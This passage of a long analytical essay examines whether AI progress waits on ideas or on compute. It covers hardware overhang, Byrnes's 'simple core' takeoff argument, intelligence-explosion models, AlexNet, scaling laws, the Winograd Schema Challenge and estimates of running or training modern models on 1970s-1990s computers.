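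These figures assume that somebody already has the program. If making it takes a long training run, the machines used for training are free afterwards to run it. For example, a company that trains a system for a hundred days on 100,000 H100s can then run 100,000 copies, if each needs one chip. The need for a large training run therefore does not remove the overhang, contrary to what Sandberg's hardware case suggests. It does limit who can have one, and others can see the large machines being built.

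### A brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, believes that training will be cheap as well. Byrnes (2025) argued in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found, and that large language models, the neural networks trained to predict text that are behind most current AI products, do not have it. His test for real general intelligence is whether a system can write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

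Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex, he wrote, is more or less one uniform learning method, with about 100 million repeating units that start out random. Its design has to fit into a rather small genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Minsky, by contrast, had emphasised the brain's hundreds of distinct parts. Byrnes pointed out that there are dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and that nobody has turned any of them into a useful program. He took this to mean that an important method has yet to be discovered.

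He guessed that about one gaming graphics card would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He thought training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using on language models in 2022. If the largest runs of that year took about 10²⁵ FLOP, training would take 10²² FLOP, or about three years on one card running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and twelve days on a hundred such cards. He also expected existing chips to be enough for hundreds of millions of copies. This agrees with the stock of chips assumed above, which could run 200 million copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each.

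Byrnes expected a sharp takeoff even if the AI never improved itself. He thought that once the new method did anything impressive, it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasted this with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that implies millions of person-years for the same gap. He also expected that tens of thousands of people or groups could train such a system, so watching the giant data centres would help governments only a little.

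On why nobody has found such a method, Byrnes conceded that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable technologies. But wheels on suitcases also came late, and nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, though the proof may turn out to be short. These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden, but they give no reason to think that this one exists. His evidence that it does is the cortex. He did not argue in the essay for his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, and said the world would probably find out quite soon whether he was right.

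Several readers replied to the essay, mainly objecting that a weak, inefficient version of the new method would come first. Its developers would run it on a very large cluster, perhaps combined with language models, and somebody would have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from there to the present systems took many years of research.

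Another reader argued from evolution, which keeps a change only if it is immediately useful or does no harm. If the brain depends on twenty innovations, each should have helped by itself, so engineers who find a few of them should see partial results. The reply was that engineers need not follow evolution's order. Someone who copies a steam engine part by part may have nothing that moves until the last part is in place.

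They also argued about Go. One critic estimated that later Go programs like AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play, two standard deviations above the median, to strongly superhuman play, 7.5 above it. For AI in general, the critic expected a slower rise of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, which would make the same climb take about 40,000 times more. Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method he expected to AlphaGo and its successors. The critic pointed out that on this analogy language models would automate much human work first, and the new method would then need vast computers and a year or two to pass the best people.

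The objection that first versions are wasteful seems to me the most serious, because Byrnes bases his estimate on the brain, which is a finished design. Chess is a fair precedent. Deep Blue won by searching 200 million positions a second. Twelve years later, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second. McCarthy was right that far less calculation would do, but the brute-force version came first, and everybody could see it coming.

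The record since 2020 also looks continuous. Each new language model has usually been somewhat better than the last, and much of the gain came from more compute. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* generalises this, arguing that intelligence uses compute in predictable ways and that progress is largely smooth. A reader objected that this rule would also have ruled out the gap between chimpanzees and people, but still expected software alone to improve AI by only about a hundredfold over six to twelve months before slow hardware limited further gains. Byrnes can accept the whole record because he thinks language models are the wrong kind of system for reaching human-level AI. If he is right, companies building data centres for language models have been enlarging the overhang of compute for whatever replaces them.

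### Can AI speed up AI research?

The sixth step no longer has to wait for a human-level machine, since language models already write code and help run experiments at AI companies. In his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an improvement makes possible.

Suppose, for example, that AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that each time they double their software's efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The first doubling takes twelve months. The time each later doubling takes depends on how much more work it needs than the one before.

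| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 18 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |

In the last row the intervals shrink so quickly that all the doublings would fit into four years, if nothing else set a limit. In the first row progress slows down, although the AIs are still improving themselves. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode, because a steady pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. The table is consistent with his argument in the long run. But if each doubling needs 1.9 times as much work, the interval falls only from twelve months to a little over nine after five more doublings, so progress would look steady for years.

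Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports simulations that begin when AI can do all AI research and that hold compute constant. The simulations gave a 57 per cent chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and an 18 per cent chance of at least ten. Because growth in compute normally supplies part of that progress, software alone would have to advance by six years' worth to produce three years of AI progress. The authors warn that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", and the results depend heavily on how fast the work needed for each doubling in software grows, which nobody has measured well.

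In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. Roughly, this means that the improvements AI makes possible do not yet speed up research enough to keep it accelerating without more people and chips. The estimate is evidence against an explosion with the systems of 2026, but it can't be used to predict whether a different method would behave the same way, which is what Byrnes asks.

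The record so far is not a safe guide to the next few years. If AI does 30 per cent of the work of research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1.4 times as fast, so a company could hand most of its programming to AI and see only a modest change. At 60 per cent research goes 2.5 times as fast, at 90 per cent ten times, and at 99 per cent a hundred times, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Research could therefore speed up abruptly even if no idea is missing, unless one of the remaining tasks is waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips.

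## What deep learning did to the claim, 2012 to 2022

The arguments about a sudden arrival assumed that some method was missing, but researchers did not agree on where to look for it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 549 people which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent the question to people from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, to a Greek association of AI researchers, and to the hundred most cited authors in the field. They got 170 responses, and each person could choose as many approaches as they liked. These are some of the results:

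| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

The second row is closest to Minsky's plan, and the last is McCarthy's. Almost a third of the responses included a method that nobody yet knew, which is the clearest expression of the view that an idea is missing. Fewer than four in ten included neural networks, and about as many included faster hardware or large datasets. The published figures do not show how many people chose all three, the combination that had just won the 2012 photo-recognition contest.

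The sample leans towards enthusiasts, since 72 responses came from the conferences on general intelligence and only 29 from the most cited authors. But the groups gave similar answers, except that 46 per cent of the first and none of the second chose copying human brains into computers.

### The winning network

The 2012 ImageNet contest set the kind of problem that McCarthy had expected to need new ideas. Each entry had to say which of 1,000 classes a photograph belonged to, and it failed if the right class was not among its five best guesses. The rival teams mostly used multi-stage systems, with much of the design done by hand. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper with a new prologue, reports an error rate of 15.3 per cent for their network and 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The network,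 now usually called AlexNet after the paper's first author, had 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable parameters. It trained for five to six days on two graphics cards.

Two of deep learning's main ideas were decades old by 2012. Several people invented backpropagation, the method of passing errors backwards through a network's layers, in the 1970s and 1980s. LeCun was using convolution in the 1980s. Convolution applies the same small detector at every position in a picture, so the network does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner and has far fewer numbers to learn.

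Two other ideas were recent. Older networks passed each unit's total through an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends, so changes to a very high or very low total had little effect and learning slowed. AlexNet's units output the total if it was positive and zero otherwise. On a smaller collection of pictures, a network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one using the S-shaped curve. The second idea was dropout, which randomly switches off about half the units in certain layers for each training example. This made it harder for the network to memorise the photographs instead of learning what they had in common.

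The resources were new too. Until shortly before, collections of labelled pictures had held tens of thousands of images, but ImageNet, the collection behind the contest, had more than 15 million. Its makers had paid people on the internet to label them. The Toronto team multiplied their share of the images 2,048 times by cutting patches out of each photograph and adding mirror images. The graphics cards let the team train a network on this much data in less than a week.

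The new type of unit shows how an idea can substitute for faster hardware. If computers double in power every year, a sixfold gain is worth about two and a half years of waiting, and Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without the new unit. They also expected their results to improve simply by waiting for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. Both new ideas and faster computers were needed, but the ideas were tiny by McCarthy's standards. The new unit takes one line of code, which a programmer in 1960 could have written but had no way to find out was important.

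According to the prologue, a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because its neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers were applying roughly McCarthy's standard, under which a machine that succeeds by heavy calculation leaves the mechanism unexplained. They were right that the network explained little, but wrong if they therefore expected it to perform badly.

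Minsky's position was less vulnerable. Krizhevsky and colleagues claimed that with enough computation and data, "learning beats programming" on complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues. Ten years earlier, Minsky's matrix had assigned neural networks to that sort of problem, where many causes each have a small effect. AlexNet's success was consistent with the matrix, and only neural networks' success on other kinds of problem would count against it.

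### What had gone wrong in 1986

A few years after the contest, Hinton gave his own diagnosis in the slides for a talk, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*. He wrote that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions about why backpropagation had disappointed people after 1986, and he gave four reasons:

1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
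3. Researchers gave the connections badly chosen starting values.
4. They used the wrong type of unit.

His figure for the computers is about right. One of AlexNet's graphics cards could do at most about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, while a typical AI researcher's computer in the late 1980s ran at 1 MIPS. The ratio is above a million even if one instruction counts as a whole FLOP. In 1976 Moravec had asked for a million times the power of a PDP-10, although he based that figure on the eye and the brain rather than on what learning requires.

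The third and fourth reasons are about ideas, so Hinton did not blame everything on resources. But the shortage of data and computing had made it hard to see which ideas were missing. Many researchers believed that nobody could train a deep network from random starting values, and Hinton had found what looked like the missing idea. He first trained the network one layer at a time on unlabelled data, so that each layer learned to model the one below it, and then used backpropagation to adjust the whole network. In 2009 he and two colleagues used this method to recognise speech sounds with an error rate of 23.0 per cent, against a previous best of 24.4 per cent.

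In the same talk, however, Hinton said that this preliminary training was not necessary. It helped mainly when there were few labelled examples for the size of the network. AlexNet did not use it. The preliminary training had seemed essential but was partly a remedy for too little data, and nobody could have known this until more data was available.

Hinton's four reasons also describe a case where McCarthy's 1976 argument about the missing slow program would give the wrong answer. By 1986 researchers had most of the right method, but the slow version looked like a failure.

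### Buying a lower error

By 2020 researchers could estimate how much improvement a given amount of compute would bring. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many networks to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web. Most were Transformers, a design Google researchers published in 2017 that lets a network draw directly on any earlier part of the text when making a prediction. The networks ranged in size from fewer than a thousand parameters (adjustable numbers) to 1.5 billion.

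The measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A network that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. If the network is of the best size for the compute available, and there is enough text, the loss follows the formula

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸. Both are in petaflop-days, and one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With 1,000 petaflop-days the formula gives 310,000^0.05, or 1.88, which means that the network typically gives the right token a probability of about 15 per cent. With 10,000 petaflop-days the loss falls to 1.68 and the probability rises to about 19 per cent. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, and cutting it by half would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much.

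"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, fell slowly but predictably as training compute grew over eight orders of magnitude. Rearranging the network mattered little if the number of parameters stayed the same, and the loss of a network with six wide layers was within 3 per cent of that of one with 48 narrower layers. McCarthy had argued that nobody could forecast human-level AI because it was waiting for ideas. This progress could be forecast from a computing budget, but only for the prediction of text. The paper's formula does not show what a network with a loss of 1.68 will be able to do that one with a loss of 1.88 cannot, and Kaplan and his co-authors expected the loss to level off somewhere above zero.

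Several researchers at OpenAI contributed to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The company then built GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest network in that study. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3 could do many tasks it had not been specially trained to do. A user described the task in ordinary language, sometimes with a few examples, and GPT-3 continued the text.

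But Kaplan and colleagues were wrong to advise, alongside the formula, that a larger budget should go mainly into a larger network. With ten times the compute, they would have made the network 5.4 times as large and trained it on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the size of GPT-3 to this advice. Two years after Kaplan's paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. It tested this with Chinchilla, a model that used the same compute as the earlier Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much training text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tasks.

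An idea could still save a great deal of compute, in this case a better ratio of training data to model size. But finding that ratio meant training more than 400 language models, which took large computers. This is the third sense of "fast enough", and the one the founders discussed least.

### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning from rewards, argued from the history of AI that general methods that take advantage of computation win in the end, and by a large margin. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps for a while. Then progress slows, and somebody overtakes them with search or learning on a much larger scale.

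His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. Most computer-chess researchers had wanted programs to use a human understanding of the game, and when Deep Blue won by search they objected that people did not play like that. McCarthy made a similar complaint about chess programs. In the speech-recognition programme of the 1970s, whose five-year schedule Samuel had thought too short, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

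Sutton blamed researchers for working as if the available computation would stay constant, when much more always became available over a slightly longer time than a typical project. If Moravec's figures are right, this is unfair to the founders' generation, because the computing power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. Sutton's advice became good after about 1990, but a student who chose a learning method in 1965 and waited for faster machines would have waited for most of a career.

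Sutton also agreed with Minsky that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and he thought researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. But while Minsky had concluded that people must design many different parts, Sutton thought they should build in only methods that let the machine discover this complexity itself.

Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that researchers still relied on human ingenuity but had moved it elsewhere. People had designed the convolution in image networks to handle objects appearing anywhere in the picture, and making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also chose the architecture and training procedure for each problem and put knowledge into the data labels. He mentioned a network for self-driving cars that mistook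 a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake because they know stop signs are red, and he thought assembling training data to teach this was no less work than building it in.

His other objections were about data and computing. A person may need only a handful of examples to learn something that takes a network millions. Large training runs were becoming too expensive for universities, and chips were improving more slowly. The computer in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Designers of neural-network chips were building them for particular kinds of network, which might not suit the next problem.

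Brooks was right about where the ingenuity had gone, and Sutton had partly conceded this, since he listed convolution among the things that modern vision systems still build in. Krizhevsky and his co-authors had also said that even ImageNet was too small to specify the problem without such prior knowledge. But the amount of human work fell. In his slides, Hinton mentions a 2014 translation network by Sutskever and two colleagues that took less than one person-year to develop and beat the previous best result on its test. Lenat's staff had spent about 2,000 person-years entering facts into Cyc.

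Brooks's worries about cost have held up less well as predictions. He thought progress that depended on very large companies was unsustainable, but the companies paid, and they made up for slower improvement in single chips by buying many more of them. His complaint about efficiency was still fair, and it resembles McCarthy's, since a method that needs millions of examples where a child needs a few lacks something the child has.

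### A test for common sense

All of Sutton's examples were skills with a clear measure of success. The founders had thought common sense was the hardest thing to program, and in 2010 Hector Levesque, who worked at the University of Toronto on representing knowledge in logic, proposed a test for it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the test's history. Levesque named the test after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. In the example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. "They" means the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second.

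Each question comes from a pair of sentences like this, which differ in a word or two that reverses the answer, so a program that ignores the changed word will be right half the time on average. Levesque also excluded pairs that a simple trick could solve. In one rejected pair, women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or, in the other version, carcinogenic, and pills can't be pregnant. In another, a racing car passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, and a program could guess the answer because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together in text.

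Many of the questions require everyday physics to work out what "it" refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, "it" is the trophy, but if it is too small, "it" is the suitcase. If a sack of potatoes has been placed above a bag of flour and "it" has to be moved first, "it" is the potatoes. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the questions in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. The standard set has 273 questions.

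In 2016 six programs entered a competition at an AI conference. In the first round they had to work out what 60 pronouns, taken mostly from books, referred to, and the best program got 58 per cent right. Most of the others relied on knowledge written by hand that covered only the examples already published, and they did no better than chance on new ones. This was McCarthy and Lenat's method on a small scale, though a few small teams were not a fair test of it.

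In 2019 language models came close to human scores on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. In May Vid Kocijan and his colleagues got 72.5 per cent on the standard set of questions with a model trained on a large amount of text and then on pronoun questions. In November another group used a similar method to reach 90.1 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for people. In 2020 GPT-3 got between 88 and 90 per cent with no special training for the task.

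Critics questioned whether these systems had common sense. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Paul Trichelair and his colleagues later judged that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. Yanai Elazar and others pointed to lax scoring, further accidental clues in the questions, and training text that could leak the answers. When they corrected for these problems, the models performed significantly worse.

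The word associations alone cannot explain the result, because a program that got all 37 of those sentences right and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent. A more worrying possibility is that the questions leaked into the training data, since they had been on the web for years. GPT-3 scored only 70 to 78 per cent on Winogrande, a newer and larger set of similar questions, though these were also meant to be harder.

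Scores also depend a good deal on how the model is tested. In the GPT-3 tests, the program put each possible answer in place of the pronoun and checked which one made the rest of the sentence more probable, so GPT-3 never had to answer a question. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reported much lower scores for later models in the family on 570 questions made from the same kind of sentence. Two of them scored 51 and 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The best scored 66, but fell to 58 when given three worked examples. A model could evidently hold enough information about a sentence to favour the right reading and still fail to use it when asked.

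Kocijan and colleagues, who included Davis and two others long involved with the challenge, concluded that solving it was not a substitute for common-sense reasoning. Hofstadter and several others had given the same warning before any program did well, so this was not a new standard adopted after programs succeeded. The result shows that a machine can learn from text alone much of what is needed to answer the questions, which few people expected in 2010. But a test of 273 sentences could not show how far that ability extends.

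### Reading before understanding

Minsky had asked whether a machine would ever know that one can pull something with a string but not push it. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested this kind of knowledge with questions about ordinary physical tasks, such as the best way to do something with household objects. GPT-3 got 80.5 per cent right when given no examples and 82.8 per cent when given several, while the best system trained for the task got 79.4 per cent. The paper reported that GPT-3 was still more than ten points worse than people, and that some of the questions might have been in its training text.

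Those scores come from a 2020 model and are a poor guide to the systems of 2026. Current chatbots usually give a sensible explanation when asked Minsky's question or the version with a frozen string. These are anecdotes, however, and a written question tests only what people can put into words. In 2022 Kocijan and his co-authors still thought that robots had an extremely limited understanding of the world they worked in, and that programs for interpreting video often had little understanding of what was happening.

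McCarthy wrote in 2007 that the programs of the day did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. He was right about those programs, but he assumed that understanding comes before learning from books, and Lenat planned Cyc in the same order. Language models did both at once. A network that gets better at predicting text picks up grammar, facts and some everyday physics together, because they all help it guess the next word. This is consistent with McCarthy's and Lenat's view that knowledge is important.

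The training text that Kaplan and his co-authors used had about 16 billion words and took up 96 gigabytes, enough to fill roughly 150 of the CD-ROMs on which Minsky thought a person's common sense would fit. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 370 years to finish it. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of this, and McCarthy could have taken the difference as a sign that the real mechanism was still missing.

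### How much was ideas?

Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the progress came from better methods. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is faster than the usual version of Moore's law, in which computer chips double in power every two years.

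Over eleven years, chips would have improved about 45-fold at that rate, and the compute needed, halving every eight months, would have fallen by a factor of about 90,000. The eight-month estimate is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent range runs from 14 months, which gives a factor of about 700, to 5 months, which gives nearly 90 million. Even so, Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute had contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods had. Besides replacing old chips with new ones, developers had bought far more chips and run them for longer.

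*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that, at the scale of training common in 2023, replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the gain from better methods, measured on a logarithmic scale. If all the improvements together had cut the computing needed by a factor of 10,000, the Transformer would have contributed a factor of about 760 and everything else a factor of only 13. Most of the remainder came from the better balance between model size and the amount of training text that Chinchilla demonstrated. This gives some support to McCarthy's view that a few large ideas matter more to progress than steady refinement.

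But the size of the gain depended on how much computation was used. All the improvements together cut the computation needed to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP by a factor of only about eight. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the factor might be 20, which is still less than the gain from hardware. The value of the best idea of the period therefore hardly shows in a small experiment, and a researcher who could run only small experiments might reasonably have dropped it. At one FLOP per instruction, even the smaller of those training runs would have taken a 1 MIPS computer about 32 years.

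## Could an old computer have run or trained a modern model?

Training a small language model of 2026 would have kept a 1 MIPS computer busy for thousands of years. This counts against McCarthy only if he was thinking of training when he wrote that old computers were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He could have meant any of four things:

- An old computer could run a finished human-level program at a useful speed.
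- It could also do the training, if the program had to learn.
- Researchers who had only old computers could have found the right method by experiment.
- The data that the method needs already existed in a form computers could read.

Having the data is not a matter of speed, but without it even the fastest computer cannot train a learning system.

### What running and training cost

A layer of a neural network computes each output by multiplying every input by a number called a weight and adding up the products. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. A network with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP to produce one token.

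In training, the computer does this calculation and then works backwards from the error. It has two more jobs for each weight:

- To find out how the weight should change, it multiplies the error at the weight's output by the signal at its input and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP.
- To pass the error down to the layer below, it multiplies the error by the weight and adds the product to what arrives there from other outputs, which takes another 2 FLOP.

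The backward pass takes 4N FLOP, so the total is 6N for each token, and training on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for writing code, derives the total in the same way, and EleutherAI, an open-model research group, gives the same formula in a guide to training compute.

Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D. Whatever the size of the network, training it costs as much as producing 3D tokens.

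These rules leave out the work of comparing each token with earlier tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their scaling study because it was a small share of the total for their networks, and the share shrinks as networks grow, according to the formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). The rule for producing a token also assumes that the program stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, which takes memory.

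aitower's online guide *Compute FLOPs* puts GPT-3's training at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing this by six times the model's 175 billion parameters gives about 300 billion training tokens. A computer that could run GPT-3 at only one token a second, which is slower than speech, would need three seconds to train on each token, or about 28,500 years in total.

The gap between running and training a model depends only on how much data the method needs. If a method could learn from 100 million tokens, which is within the range of estimates for what a child hears in ten years, the same calculation gives a training time of nine and a half years. A method that needed as little data as a child would put training almost within reach of any computer that could run the trained model, but nobody has such a method.

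### Three old computers

The table below applies the two rules to three machines. The first is a PDP-10 of about 1970, which ran at 1 MIPS. The calculation generously counts one instruction as one FLOP. The second is the Cray-1, a 1976 supercomputer that peaked at 160 million FLOP per second. The third is ASCI Red, an American government supercomputer that in December 1996 became the first machine to pass 10¹² FLOP per second.

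GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, has 124 million parameters, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023) estimates that GPT-2 was trained on 28 billion tokens. Supra-50M, an open model from 2026, has 50 million parameters. The table assumes it was trained on a billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives 20 as the ratio the Chinchilla study found best, and says later work put it nearer 25. Makers of small models often use far more text, so the training times for Supra-50M may be much too short.

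| Model and task | 1 MIPS computer | Cray-1 | ASCI Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, one token | 4 days | 36 minutes | 0.35 seconds |
| GPT-3, training | 10 billion years | 62 million years | 10,000 years |
| GPT-2 small, one token | 4 minutes | 1.6 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, training | 660,000 years | 4,100 years | 8 months |
| Supra-50M, one token | 100 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
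| Supra-50M, training | 9,500 years | 59 years | 3.5 days |

Memory is often a tighter limit than speed. At one byte per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 175 gigabytes, while the PDP-10's main memory held about 1.2 megabytes and the Cray-1's at most 8. Even Supra-50M would fill the memories of more than forty PDP-10s. A program could keep the parameters on disk, but it would have to read all of them again for each token. At a million bytes a second, about the speed of a good disk in the 1970s, this would add two days to the four GPT-3 would already need per token. ASCI Red, the fastest computer of the mid-1990s, had about 600 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold GPT-3, and could have run it at nearly three tokens a second.

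### Language models on old hardware

People have tried running small models on actual old computers. EXO Labs, which makes software for running AI on ordinary computers, describes one attempt in *Running Llama on Windows 98*. The company bought a Pentium II PC with 128 megabytes of memory for £118.88. The PC ran at 350 MHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*. The company used a 26-year-old compiler and a 700-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

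A model with 260,000 parameters produced 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million produced about one. EXO Labs estimated that Llama 3.2 1B, which has a billion parameters, would produce 0.0093 tokens a second, taking nearly two minutes for each. It based the estimate on a test of the part of the model that fitted into memory, and allowed for the time to read the rest from disk.

These results are a check on the 2N rule. Under the rule, the 15-million-parameter model needs about 31 million FLOP per second to produce 1.03 tokens a second, which is less than a tenth of the processor's clock rate. SupraLabs, the maker of Supra-50M, reports that a user ran its model at about 1.3 tokens a second on a roughly 26-year-old 1 GHz Athlon processor. That is 130 million FLOP per second, or 13 per cent of the clock rate. Programs evidently reach only a small part of a processor's top speed, so the times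 in the table could easily be ten times too short. SupraLabs called the output coherent, but the user found the model "somewhat silly and inconsistent".

Training on old hardware is rarer. *ATTN/11*, by the programmer dbrll, describes a transformer that learned its task in five and a half minutes on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The model has one layer and 1,216 parameters, and it uses 19.2 of the machine's 32 kilobytes of memory. Its task is to reverse a row of eight digits, so that 4 7 4 9 6 3 6 5 becomes 5 6 3 6 9 4 7 4. This is harder for a network than it sounds, because it must send each digit to a place that depends only on the digit's position.

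The first version, in Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours to train on the real machine. Giving each part of the network its own learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, cut the estimate to two and a half hours. Rewriting the program in assembly language with whole-number arithmetic brought it down to five and a half minutes, so better programming alone cut the time about seventy-fold.

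But dbrll already knew the transformer design and tested the arithmetic on a modern computer before writing the assembly code. The experiment shows that the old machine could train a tiny transformer, but it doesn't show that someone with only that machine could have invented one.

In an online discussion of the program, the commenter dbrll agreed with McCarthy that ideas, not hardware, had always been the bottleneck, and claimed that a Cray X-MP of 1984 could have trained a model with seven to ten million parameters in six months. The 6ND rule supports this, since six months at a billion FLOP per second is enough for about 26 tokens per parameter at the larger size. A second claim, that a mid-1990s Cray T3E could have handled GPT-2 small, is too optimistic for training. Training the model on a T3E with 512 processors would have taken more than two years without a break at the machine's top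 speed of about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and several times that at a realistic speed.

The last column of the table below shows how large a model each old computer could have trained in a year. Assuming 20 tokens of training text per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP, and solving for N gives the values in the column. The memory limit assumes 8 bytes per parameter, as in dbrll's program, which needs three copies of each parameter in different number formats.

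| Computer | Largest model that fits in memory for training | Largest model it could train in a year |
|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 | 150,000 parameters | 510,000 parameters |
| Cray-1 | 1 million | 6.5 million |
| ASCI Red | 74 billion | 510 million |

On the PDP-10 and the Cray-1, memory is a tighter limit than speed, unless the programmer keeps moving data to and from disk. On ASCI Red the limit is speed. The ratio of 20 comes from research on much larger models, so the figures for the two older machines are only a rough guide.

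### A 1989 network with 33 years of ideas

In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun and his colleagues had trained on handwritten digits in 1989, to test how much newer ideas could improve it. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on the original Sun workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

The original pictures had probably been lost, so he shrank pictures from MNIST, a later collection of handwritten digits. His copy got 4.09 per cent of 2,007 test pictures wrong, compared with 5 per cent in 1989. He then added newer methods one after another:

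| Change | Passes through the training pictures | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 4.09% |
| An error measure suited to choosing one class out of ten | 23 | 4.38% |
| A newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifting the pictures by up to one point | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout, with the type of unit that AlexNet used | 80 | 1.59% |

Together the changes cut the number of mistakes from 82 to 32, with the same pictures and no extra computation to run the network. The extra training passes, however, would have stretched the 1989 training from three days to almost twelve. The old method made 54 mistakes when trained on 50,000 pictures for 100 passes. Combining more pictures with the newer methods cut the mistakes to 24. Karpathy was running out of easy improvements by then, and he wrote that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. Several later inventions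 help mainly in much larger networks.

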